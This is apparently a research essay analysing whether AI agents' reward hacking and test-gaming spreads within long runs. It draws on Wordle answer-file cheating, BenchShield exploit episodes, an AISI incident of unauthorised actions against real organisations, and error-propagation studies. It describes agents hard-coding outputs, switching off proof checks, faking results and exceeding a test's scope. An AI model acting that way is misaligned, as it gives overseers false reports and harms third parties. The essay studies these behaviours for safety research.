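Suppose finding the exploit takes 30 steps and using it takes two, and the agent always does whatever is quicker. It will game the first time only if the honest solution would take more than 32 steps. After that, it will game whenever the honest solution would take more than two steps. The agent is no more willing to game than before, but gaming is now the quicker option in many more cases.

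Real exploits can take this much effort. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, several exploit attempts needed 30 to 40 steps or more. Attempted exploits still used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reasoning trace from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had used a decrypted file to cheat at one word game and was considering whether the same approach would work in the next. Discovery could explain why models that cheated once in the paper's repeated games of Wordle almost always cheated again, although the other accounts could explain it too.

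An agent that discovers a weakness in a test may exploit it repeatedly, but the first shortcut is only partly the cause of the later ones. An agent that read the test, noticed the weakness and fixed the code honestly would know almost as much as one that exploited it. Taking the shortcut adds only the knowledge that it works and, perhaps, that nobody objects. To test whether taking it matters apart from that knowledge, someone could give an agent with a clean history a note describing the weakness. If that agent then games as often as one that has already taken the shortcut, having taken it made no difference.

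### Shared causes that imitate contagion

Now suppose the stored revenue figure is wrong because the old pipeline counted some sales twice. A correct calculation won't match it, and the stored figures for later steps that use revenue will be wrong too. At each of these tests, the agent has to either fail or game the test. It may game five tests because of the same double-counting error, without any shortcut having made the next more likely.

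*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an impossible requirement in which a test expected 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of the correct 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol considered returning a number that would equal 212 but appear as 210, and remarked in its reasoning that this felt like cheating. In 97% of the study's 467 cheating episodes, two judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. An agent that cheats knowingly may therefore be responding to a bad test rather than to shortcuts it took earlier in the run.

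A weak checker can produce the same pattern even when honest solutions exist. If every test uses a fixed file, an agent can game every step of the pipeline in the same way, and larger projects have more steps. In *SpecBench* (2026), the worst-case measure of reward hacking was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The paper attributes the trend mainly to the growing number of parts that have to work together.

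Models also differ in how prone they are to gaming. On Roth and colleagues' benchmark, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, so pooling runs from both models would make events cluster. Separating the results by model removes this source of clustering but leaves the differences between runs of the same model.

An honest mistake can also be a shared cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 84% of fabrication in failed coding runs began at or after the step where recovery became impossible, and concludes that fabrication results from failure rather than causing it. If the pipeline agent accidentally deleted its only copy of the input data, it might then invent several results, and the deletion would be their shared cause. If an earlier shortcut had made recovery impossible, the same inventions would be an example of sunk commitments.

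### Forces that thin events out

An error message can make later gaming less likely by prompting the agent to go back and do the work properly. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents that notice a mistake usually do so only after an error message. When nothing is visibly broken, agents catch the mistake in about one run in seven. A successful shortcut makes a failing test pass, so this kind of correction is more likely after a shortcut that fails.

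A supervisor who finds the hard-coded figure might change the tests to use fresh data each time, which would prevent the same shortcut throughout the pipeline. Exploits can also run out. If only five tests use a fixed file, the agent can hard-code at most five figures. This is Pólya's urn in reverse, since each instance of gaming leaves one fewer opportunity for another, and it makes counts vary less between runs than they would if the events were independent.

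These forces can hide contagion, so finding no clustering doesn't rule it out. For example, if a shortcut uses up half of the remaining openings but doubles the agent's chance of gaming at each one left, the expected number of further events stays the same.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two changes to the pipeline would help distinguish between several of the explanations. One removes every trace of the shortcut that the agent can read, while a compiled library keeps returning the false figure. The other corrects the faulty step and everything built on it but leaves the record of the shortcut in place. Further evidence would come from comparing later exploits with the first exploit and from changing who appears to have written the hard-coded line.

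Contaminated context and discovery would produce similar results in all of these comparisons. The note that describes the weakness without showing anyone exploiting it would help distinguish them, because it supplies the knowledge but no precedent. If several causes contribute, each change would only partly reduce gaming.

| Explanation | Does the effect survive removal of the text? | Does it spread to different exploits? | Does it depend on who took the shortcut? | Does it vanish when the false result is repaired? |
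|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated context | No | Little; mainly to similar ones | No | No, while the example stays visible |
| Sunk commitments | Mostly, because later work still depends on the false result | Yes, to any that hide the problem | Partly; only the agent's own shortcut needs admitting | Yes |
| Self-consistency | No | Yes, possibly including false reports | Yes | No, while the record shows an unauthorised shortcut |
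| Discovery | No, unless the agent finds the exploit again | No; the same exploit recurs wherever it works | No | No; someone has to repair the checker |
| Shared cause | Yes | Depends on the cause | No | No, unless the repair also removes the cause |

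## Repeated gaming in recorded agent runs

Most records of gaming give a single yes or no for each run, so they cannot show whether an agent that gamed once did it again. Two groups of researchers have collected more detail. One had models play ten word games in a row and recorded which games they cheated in. Models that cheated once almost always cheated again. The other group collected several hundred runs, mostly of command-line work, and had annotators mark every separate exploit. Three in four agents that gamed did so in only one way. These results are compatible because the first group counted games in which a model cheated, while the second counted separate exploits.

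### Ten games of Wordle

In Wordle, the player has a few guesses to find a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are correct. Roth and colleagues also gave the models a mock file system with the answer in one of its files. The software recorded a hack whenever a model opened that file. This rule requires no human or AI judge, but it also counts it as a hack when a model opens the file out of curiosity.

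Each run consisted of ten games, and the model remembered the earlier ones in full. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 runs each. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always opened it again. The hack rate after an earlier hack was substantially higher than the overall rate, and Roth and colleagues concluded that hacking is "addictive".

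Addiction would mean that cheating made the models more willing to cheat. The comparison can't show that, because the overall rate includes the games before a model found the file. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the file in each game, and once it finds the file, opens it in that game and every later one. It would hack in 41% of all games and in 100% of the games after its first hack, even though its willingness to cheat never changes.

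The runs may also have differed from the start, but fixed differences between them fit badly with a late start followed by almost unbroken hacking. If half the runs had hacked in every game and half in none, the rate would be 50% overall and 100% after a hack, but the hacking would have begun in the first game. If each run has its own fixed chance of hacking, every order of a given number of hacks is equally likely. Six hacks can fall among ten games in 210 ways, and only one puts all six at the end. Pólya's urn gives the same probabilities, so it fits just as badly. Something seems to have changed in these runs at about the time of the first hack.

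The simplest explanation is that the model learned where the file was. Roth and colleagues tested six ways of hiding it, running each model 30 times on each. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the file's location. In the next, the file was in the model's home directory among some decoys, and one command would list them all. In the hardest, the file was encrypted and deep in a crowded directory tree. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. Neither had hacked in the ten-game test.

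Those two models were evidently willing to use the answer but did not go looking for it. Knowing its location was enough, since no earlier hack could have encouraged the first one in each run. But a prompt that tells a model where the answer is may look like permission to read it. Qwen and Kimi may also differ from the three models that hacked in the ten-game test. Those three hacked less often when the file was better hidden, as the discovery explanation predicts, but they may also have found a long search not worth the effort.

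Once a model had found the file, it had little reason to stop using it. The paper's sample prompt does not forbid opening other files, and it states that file operations don't count as turns. Trouble with the game may have led to the first hack, since models generally hacked more often when they had fewer guesses. But a difficult word affects only one game, so it cannot explain why the hacking continued in later games.

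Moving the file after every game would help show whether models repeat the hack only because they know where the file is, or also because the first hack makes them more likely to hack again. If only the location matters, the second search should take about as long as the first. A faster or more determined search would suggest that the first hack had a further effect, although the model would also have learned that such files exist.

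### Separate exploits in longer runs

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing longer and more varied work. From more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, they selected 456 with complete records. Of these, 383 came from Terminal-Bench 3, a set of hard command-line tasks. Three annotators reviewed every run and divided any gaming into exploit episodes. They found 419 episodes across 314 runs, 80 of which had more than one.

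Zheng and colleagues did not compare these counts with what independence predicts, but the figures are sufficient for a rough test. Under the independent model, the number of episodes per run follows a Poisson distribution. The selection probably favoured runs with gaming, so the number of runs without any is not informative. A zero-truncated Poisson distribution avoids this problem by describing only the runs with at least one event. With rate λ, those runs average λ/(1 − e^−λ) events. The observed average is 419/314, or 1.334, which makes λ about 0.608. The share of these runs with exactly one episode should then be

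λe^−λ/(1 − e^−λ) = 72.7%.

The other 27.3% of the 314 runs comes to about 86 runs with more than one episode, compared with the 80 observed.

The 105 episodes beyond the first in each run fell in 80 runs instead of the expected 86, which means slightly more clustering. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't rule out real differences between runs. If each run's rate came from an exponential distribution, in which many runs have a rate near zero and a few have a high one, the expected number would be 79. So the totals show no clear clustering of separate exploits, but they would look almost the same if runs varied a good deal in how prone they were to gaming.

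Including the runs without gaming changes the answer completely:

| Runs included in the calculation | Expected runs with any gaming | Expected runs with more than one episode |
|---|---|---|
| The 314 runs with gaming | 314, by construction | 86 |
| All 456 selected runs | 274 | 107 |
| All 31,000 runs, supposing no others had gaming | 416 | 3 |
| Observed | 314 | 80 |

Gaming looks more evenly spread than chance would predict when compared against the 456 selected runs, but tightly clustered when compared against the full 31,000. Neither comparison is sound, because nobody has shown that the unselected runs were free of gaming, and the share of gaming among the selected runs (69%) depends on how Zheng and colleagues chose them. The collection also includes exploits that people deliberately elicited, and an agent prompted to game in one way may have had little reason to try another.

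The definition of an episode also hides much of the repetition. Annotators counted retries through the same channel as one episode, so an agent that opened the answer file in seven Wordle games would probably have one episode. The count would not show the pattern that Roth and colleagues called addictive. Annotators counted a second episode only if it had an independent causal route. If an agent faked a result and then faked another to hide the first, annotators might well have counted the two as one episode. The count would then leave out the events that the sunk-commitment explanation predicts.

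Agents may also have had little need for a second exploit. The median first success came 76% of the way through the run, and an agent that has passed the checker has nothing more to gain by gaming it. An agent whose first attempt fails, however, has a reason to try again. In one run, an agent asked to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, switched off part of the check and received full marks for an invalid proof. In the same run, it also tried to tamper with stored build files but abandoned the attempt. Difficulty with the proof could have led to both attempts, without either one causing the other.

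Still, 234 of the 314 runs with gaming had no second, separate exploit. If taking one shortcut made agents more willing to game in general, as the self-consistency explanation predicts, the effect was usually too weak to produce an unrelated exploit before the run ended. This evidence is limited because some tasks may have had only one weakness to exploit.

### Differences between tasks, prompts and models

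In the BenchShield runs, the median first gaming attempt came 60% of the way through a run, later than the 50% expected if attempts were equally likely at every point. Zheng and colleagues observed that agents usually did legitimate work first, although they began looking around early.

Thaman offers a reason why gaming might increase later in a task. In chains of linked tasks, exploit rates were low at one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. In all four task families, the fifth step was the first whose result the agents could not check themselves, and Thaman attributes the jump to this. Contagion is not a good explanation, because Thaman's rates depend only on the first exploit in each chain, which contagion does not make more likely. The shape of the curve is uncertain, though, because each model attempted only five chains of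 each length.

Differences between tasks can also make gaming cluster, but only if the differences are large. Thaman found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 7.5% of data-pipeline tasks and 14.5% of performance-optimisation tasks, with the other two families in between. If a long run stayed within one of these families, the variation between families would produce a correlation of only about 0.007 between gaming on any two tasks in the run. This correlation is far too small to explain agents that game almost every time after the first.

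Other sets of tasks may differ more. Roth and colleagues cite a figure of 30% for the share of o3's runs that involved gaming on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one of those tasks, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, as the most open to gaming. An agent that spent days on a series of similar tasks could game many of them without any event causing another. Its instructions could have a similar effect, because they apply throughout the run. When Roth and colleagues told five models to avoid hacks and play fair, all five hacked less, but hacking did not stop entirely.

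Models also differ in how prone they are to gaming, although this proneness may not be a single trait. According to *Why do models task game*, models that cheat more often as agents also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a command-line tool that does not exist. The post treats this as weak evidence for a general tendency to make things up, and suggests that developers' priorities could also explain both behaviors.

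Roth and colleagues found contrary evidence when they tested 12 models on games with a hidden answer file and on games with an exploitable bug. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden file but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56% of runs and exploited the bug in 32%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.01. Twelve models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but how often a model uses one kind of exploit seems to be a poor predictor of how often it uses another. A shared cause may therefore be specific to a combination of model and task, such as a model that tends to search directories working on a project with answers in one of them.

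### Unsanctioned actions in a cyber evaluation

In July 2026, some agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Their actions broke the limits of the test instead of gaming its goal, so they are not strictly gaming events. But they raise the same question of whether misconduct is concentrated in a few runs.

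AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions had fallen on runs at random, the expected number of affected runs would be

122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) ≈ 18.

Differences between models explain part of the gap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. But Mythos 5's actions were also concentrated in a few of its own runs. If its 17 actions had been spread at random across its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 of them. They affected nine, and the chance of a random spread affecting nine or fewer is about 1 in 3,000.

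That rules out independent actions at one fixed rate for Mythos 5, but it does not establish contagion. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, which could have caused several actions in the same run. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake isn't the whole explanation. AISI was also unsure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that believed this might keep acting on it until something changed its mind.

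AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours that came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If each of the ten affected runs contained just one episode, there would be no repetition within any run.

One agent also left material in public that later agents found and used. This contagion means the runs cannot be treated as independent. Restarting an agent with an empty memory would not prevent the contagion, because the material is outside the agent's history.

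### How the counting unit changes the answer

Counting gaming events is difficult even within a single run. In one BenchShield task, an agent had to extract mathematics problems and their answers from PDFs, write a program to grade solutions, run a particular model on the problems, and report its accuracy. The agent wrote a grading program that stored the visible test cases and could look up the verdict its caller expected. It then built the results file from the correct answers without running the model. These are three tricks in two pieces of submitted work, but they might count as one episode if the agent was carrying out a single plan to fake the evaluation.

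An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Ten runs have 20 subtasks each. In one run, the agent finds a file of answers at the fifth subtask and uses it for that subtask and the 15 that follow, running three commands each time. The other nine runs have no gaming.

| Unit | Events | Runs affected if events fell at random | Runs actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 48 | 9.9 | 1 |
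| Subtask | 16 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Episode (all uses of the file) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting commands exaggerates the clustering, because each use of the file takes three commands. Counting episodes removes the clustering, even though the agent has corrupted 16 results. Counting subtasks, such as Wordle games, is most useful for estimating how much of a long project will be unreliable. The episode count is better for judging whether an agent that has used one exploit will look for another, for example after someone blocks access to the answer file.

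Detection errors can also look like clustering. Zheng and colleagues gave an AI model the task description, transcript and result for each of 40 runs and asked whether the agent had gamed. The model was right only 36% of the time, because it missed most of the real exploits and flagged most of the honest runs. If a judge like this mistook a harmless habit for gaming, it might flag the habit every time it appeared in a run, and an agent that never gamed would seem to have done so repeatedly.

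A better record would list each opportunity, whether the agent took it, and which exploit it used. Researchers could then measure the chance of repeating an exploit separately from the chance of trying a new one. Roth and colleagues came closest to this, since every Wordle game offered the same opportunity and the software recorded whether the model took it. The published BenchShield totals do not include the opportunities that agents passed up, so a run with one exploit could come from an agent that passed up five other opportunities or from one that never had a second one.

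## What ordinary mistakes show about dependence between steps

Researchers have labelled far more honest mistakes than the 419 exploit episodes in BenchShield. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues assembled 74,739 steps, each labelled correct or wrong, of which 6,994 were wrong. Because the correct steps are labelled too, researchers can compare how often agents err just after a mistake with how often they err otherwise.

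Some of the mechanisms that could spread gaming would also spread mistakes. An agent can copy its own bad code or build on a false result whether it cheated or made a mistake. But gaming can be deliberate, and an agent that knows a working exploit can choose to use it again days later. Mistakes also tend to cause error messages, which prompt corrections, while a successful shortcut makes a test pass. These differences suggest that gaming could persist longer than mistakes. Over a few steps, though, mistakes may cluster more tightly than gaming, because agents often retry a command that has just failed.

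Ordinary mistakes and gaming overlap slightly in the study. One of its types of mistake is making a check pass superficially, for example by hard-coding the output. The family that includes this type accounts for only 182 of 6,967 classified mistakes, so the results are mostly about honest error.

### Wrong steps in 2,518 runs

The study covers 565 software engineering runs, 1,851 runs of computer use in a terminal, and 102 biological data analysis runs. The software and terminal runs, which have labels on every step, average about 30 steps. A step counts as wrong if it commits the agent to something, is a mistake given the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Rahman and colleagues released a selection of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

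In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

After making a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of these runs, they never noticed the mistake. Agents recovered far more often in software engineering (72%) than in computer use (19%). Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between task types to feedback, since a failing test can lead a software agent to fix a problem that it did not identify in its own reasoning.

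They also had an AI model read each run and classify every mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and still 39% in the last. This decline is more direct evidence of contagion than the error rates, because it concerns what caused each mistake. However, the classifications depend on one model's reading of the transcripts, and a second model agreed only moderately well about which mistakes were fresh.

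### How differences between runs produce the same rates

A jump from 3.0% to 40.4% looks like strong evidence that one mistake leads to the next. But runs that differ from the start can produce nearly the same figures. Suppose the agent errs on 2% of steps in 95% of runs and on 60% of steps in the other 5%, and no mistake affects any other. The pooled error rate after a correct step is then

(0.95 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 3.2%,

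and after a wrong step it is

(0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.6²) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 37.5%.

The bad runs contain only 2% of the correct steps but 61% of the wrong ones. After a wrong step, the run is therefore probably a bad one, so the next step is likely to be wrong too.

An older result that Wang and colleagues cite has the same ambiguity. When GPT-4 edited code using a program called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed attempt. The failure may have made the model's later attempts worse, or the edits that failed may have been harder to begin with.

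Pooling distorts another result in the same study. Across all the runs, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered less often than those that did not, which makes noticing look harmful. This is because agents noticed more of their mistakes in computer use, where they rarely recovered whether or not they noticed.

### How long the dependence lasts

If the software figures came from a two-state chain, in which each step depends only on the one before, the correlation between neighbouring steps would be 0.404 − 0.030, or about 0.37. It would fall below 0.01 after five steps, and a burst of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average. In computer use, the correlation would take eight steps to fall below 0.01, and bursts would last 2.4 steps on average. An agent that works for days may take thousands of steps, so under this model a mistake on the first morning would have almost no effect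 on steps taken that afternoon or the next day.

Bursts this short may also be single episodes. If an agent types an invalid command and then repeats it, annotators may record two wrong steps for one misunderstanding.

But rates for neighbouring steps alone cannot show that a chain is the right model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of steps do not determine the probability of a whole run with more than two steps. The chance of a clean run depends on the first-event hazard, which is the chance of a mistake at each step when none has yet occurred.

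The published totals allow a rough estimate of that hazard. In software engineering, 306 runs had no mistake and 259 had at least one. In TRAVERSE, clean software runs averaged 35.8 steps, and the first mistake in the others came at about the 19th step. If the full set was similar, agents took about 15,800 steps up to and including any first mistake, and made 259 first mistakes, a rate of 1.6% per step. The same calculation for computer use gives 1.9%.

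These rates are well below the 3.0% and 5.3% measured after correct steps in general. The remaining mistakes that followed a correct step must have come from runs that had already gone wrong, so the rate in those runs has to be much higher:

| Situation | Chance that the next step is wrong, software engineering | Chance that the next step is wrong, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake so far | about 1.6% (estimate) | about 1.9% (estimate) |
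| Earlier mistake, but last step correct | about 12% (estimate) | about 15% (estimate) |
| Last step wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

In a two-state chain, the first two rows would be equal, because one correct step cancels the effect of any earlier mistake. Here they differ by a factor of seven or eight. Whatever made these runs go wrong usually outlasted a single correct step, so the dependence lasts longer than it would in such a chain.

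A mixture of runs, each with its own constant error rate, doesn't fit the software runs either. In TRAVERSE, the software runs with at least one mistake averaged about 28 steps. At a constant error rate, a single mistake would come at about step 14 on average, and the first of several would come sooner. The first mistake actually came at about step 19 on average, so in many of these runs the error rate rose after a good start.

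The change may have been the first mistake itself, as contagion predicts, or a change in the kind of work. A step that only reads something cannot count as a mistake under the study's definition, and an agent fixing a bug usually reads much of the code it needs before editing any. Mistakes would then be concentrated in the editing steps even if none led to another. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that the decisive errors in coding runs fell mostly in a few stages, with setup errors early and edits in the wrong place and misread test results late. Measuring errors per opportunity, with reading steps left out, would remove some of this clustering.

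Some of the difference between clean and error-filled runs may also come from the use of different labelling procedures for failed and successful runs. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised their step labels against earlier datasets, including the one from Li and colleagues. For each failed run in that dataset, an annotator started from the failing test, found the step that produced the error, then looked for the earlier decision that led to it. This method is good for finding causes, but it selects steps that are linked to each other. For successful runs, annotators looked for redundant or reverted steps instead.

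Li and colleagues also describe a shared cause that applies directly to gaming, namely tasks that are too hard for the models. All five models they tested failed on 65 of the 340 task categories. On these tasks the models often behaved alike, inventing evidence, presenting placeholder output as real results, or stopping early. An agent whose project included several such tasks might fake one result after another because it could not do the work.

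### Comparing each run with itself

A better test for contagion controls for differences between runs by comparing attempts by the same model at the same task, so neither the model nor the task can explain why the attempts differ. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. Lee selected the 515 model-task pairs with both successful and failed attempts.

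For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool counted as a deviation. Lee then analyzed 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, comparing each run only with its own average. After a deviation, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a deviation too, against a baseline of 18.1%.

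This comparison answers the objection about good and bad runs, because a run that deviated on 60% of calls throughout, with no link between one call and the next, would not contribute to the increase. The true association may be a few points higher, since subtracting each run's average biases the estimate downward when runs are short, and these runs had only about 23 pairs each.

The method cannot correct for causes that last for only part of a run. If one subtask requires ten calls to an unlisted tool, those calls produce nine consecutive pairs of deviations, although none caused the next. In one failed run, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub and matched a successful run for five steps. It then fetched a web page with an unlisted tool, made 32 more unlisted calls, and never wrote the file it needed. The first fetch may have caused the later calls, or the model may already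 have lost track of what it was looking for.

A deviation also may not be a mistake, since an unusual tool can work well. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run might make the agent both stick to the usual tools and succeed. Lee proposes an experiment that would branch runs from the same point and steer only some of them back to the usual tools.

Lee's other results suggest that a deviation has little lasting effect. Runs that deviated early were no more likely to fail than those that deviated late. Successful and failed runs used the listed tools about equally until halfway through, and a clear gap appeared only towards the end. If the 22.7-point effect faded as in a two-state chain, about one point would remain after three calls. Lee nevertheless interprets the results as gradual, self-reinforcing drift. Such drift is possible if many small deviations add up, but a series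 of difficult subtasks would produce much the same pattern.

### Wrong decisions and wrong beliefs

An agent can make one wrong decision and then act sensibly on a false belief for a long time. Step labels mark the wrong decision but may not show that the agent is still acting on that belief. In more than 80% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was labelled correct.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured beliefs instead. They reconstructed what an agent's history implied about its task, such as the contents of a customer's order, and compared this with the truth at every step. They counted each unbroken stretch of steps with a large enough discrepancy as one burst of error.

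For retail customer-service tasks, a Bernoulli process, which treats each step as an independent toss of a biased coin with the same average error rate, produced less clustering and fewer large bursts than the observed errors. A two-state chain reproduced more of the persistence. Independence is therefore a poor model of these errors, but the chain's better fit does not establish contagion, because a hidden state that switches on and off can produce the same sequences.

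This kind of measurement also makes some clustering almost inevitable. If an agent misreads an order at step 10 and corrects itself at step 30, it has a false belief at every step in between, so a single mistake would count as a burst of 20 steps. Similarly, a faked result that stays in a project for two days is one gaming event with a long-lasting effect.

How long false beliefs lasted depended on the task. In a puzzle that required agents to keep track of a changing state, the largest burst grew from 7 to 490 on Song and Cai's scale as the runs got longer. In simulated household tasks, agents usually abandoned false beliefs quickly. In the retail tasks, early signs of trouble predicted later errors only modestly, and task difficulty predicted them about as well. Task difficulty may therefore account for some of the apparent persistence.

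In 56 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found another kind of lasting cause, a faulty plan or policy that the agent would have followed again if someone had restored its earlier state. Later errors in such a run can all come from that plan or policy without one causing the next.

### Matching first mistakes with clean steps

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, describe a way to measure how much a first mistake raises the risk of later ones. ReCAPA is a system for correcting agents that act in simulated homes and in the game Minecraft. The method borrows the logic of a case-control study, in which medical researchers compare patients with similar people who do not have the disease:

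1. Find the first mistake in each run. This step is the case.
2. Find a step in another run where the agent has made no mistakes so far. Match it to the case by subgoal, length of task, type of scene and the state of the run.
3. Check that both runs continue for at least k more steps.
4. Measure how often the agent errs k steps after the cases and k steps after the matched controls, and subtract the second rate from the first.

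The result is the error propagation rate at lag k. A value of 0.3 at lag 10 means the chance of an error ten steps later is 30 percentage points higher after a first mistake than after a matched clean step. Zeng and colleagues recommend plotting the rate for several values of k and resampling whole runs to estimate its uncertainty. They advise using only short lags, or giving extra weight to similar runs that continued, if many runs end soon after a mistake.

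In simulated household tasks, the rate at lag 10 was about 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5, and above 0.45 for Claude 4 Sonnet. With ReCAPA's corrections, the rate was 0.08. A two-state chain with the software-engineering figures would give a rate near zero. Part of the difference may arise because any departure from a reference solution counts as an error, so an agent can keep accumulating errors while following a different route that still reaches the goal.

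The same method could measure contagion in gaming. Each case would be an agent's first gaming event, matched with a control run of the same model on the same task in which the agent reached the same opportunity but didn't take it. Both agents should have read the vulnerable test, or the comparison would mix the effect of gaming with the effect of discovering the weakness. Researchers would then count gaming at later opportunities in both runs. They would also have to account for runs that end when a shortcut passes the final check, because those runs offer no later opportunities.

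Matching can control only for differences that someone has measured. With an average gaming rate of 1%, the beta mixture and Pólya's urn from the earlier example would both give a propagation rate of about 9 percentage points at every lag, although only the urn involves contagion. A propagation rate that fell to zero within a few opportunities would be evidence against both, and would suggest a short-lived influence or a cause confined to one stretch of the run.

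## Experiments that change what the agent appears to have done

A researcher can test whether gaming leads to more gaming by choosing at random whether the agent's history includes a shortcut, then letting the agent continue the same task from the same point. The choice is unrelated to how prone a run is to gaming, so any shared cause of earlier and later gaming affects both groups equally, and any difference in later gaming comes from the history. Records of past runs cannot be used to test this because they do not include what the agent would have done next if it had not gamed.

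Inserting a shortcut therefore distinguishes Pólya's urn from the beta mixture, as erasing one would. Under the mixture, the chance of gaming at the next opportunity stays at 1%, because a shortcut the researcher wrote is not evidence about the run's p. Wang and colleagues count injected histories among the few designs that support claims that errors cause further errors.

### Wrong answers in a running total

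In the clearest experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

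A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error did not make every later turn count as wrong. If errors were independent, accuracy per turn should have stayed level, but it fell as the conversation went on.

As a conversation gets longer, it also accumulates mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. Every version had the same number of turns before turn 100, so length cannot explain differences between versions at that turn. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors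 when its context contains its own earlier errors.

Larger models did better on long runs but not on histories that contained errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the share of wrong answers in it increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another wrong sum after many wrong sums.

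Since only the history changed, this is true contagion. But the researchers spread wrong answers through the whole history, while an agent that games once in several hundred opportunities has a mostly honest record. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about the effect of a single gaming event.

Hiding the history reduced the effect. When Gemma3 12B could see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. This worked because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. An agent rebuilding a data pipeline needs much more of its past, and forgetting a shortcut would not remove it from the code. Telling models to recheck their previous total before each turn had mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner.

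Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that something like it occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated housework). Nobody edited the histories of those runs, so these estimates have the same ambiguity as the step labels in TRAVERSE.

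### A wrong count that persists

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a follow-up from October, shows how a single error can last without causing new ones. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time with thinking switched off. Its tasks included numbering each record, and it numbered all 8,000 correctly.

Serval then changed one count in the model's own earlier output, at about step 100, to make it ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. In a second version, each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, and all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

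The model made no further mistakes in the first version under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, because it correctly added one each time, but every later number was wrong under Serval's scoring. A hard-coded revenue figure could likewise make later results wrong without any further gaming.

Serval also induced errors by placing a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count went wrong in 20 of 20 runs with the block and in none without it, and the result was the same on a second computer. Once wrong, the count rarely recovered, and on one of the computers 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong number. The block affected the model's addition much less, if at all. The output alone would show heavy clustering of errors, although the block started them and the model then carried the wrong number forward. A long stretch of irrelevant program output might affect an agent in a similar way.

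### Models that think before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning trained these models to think, and it may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh. The model's reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers.

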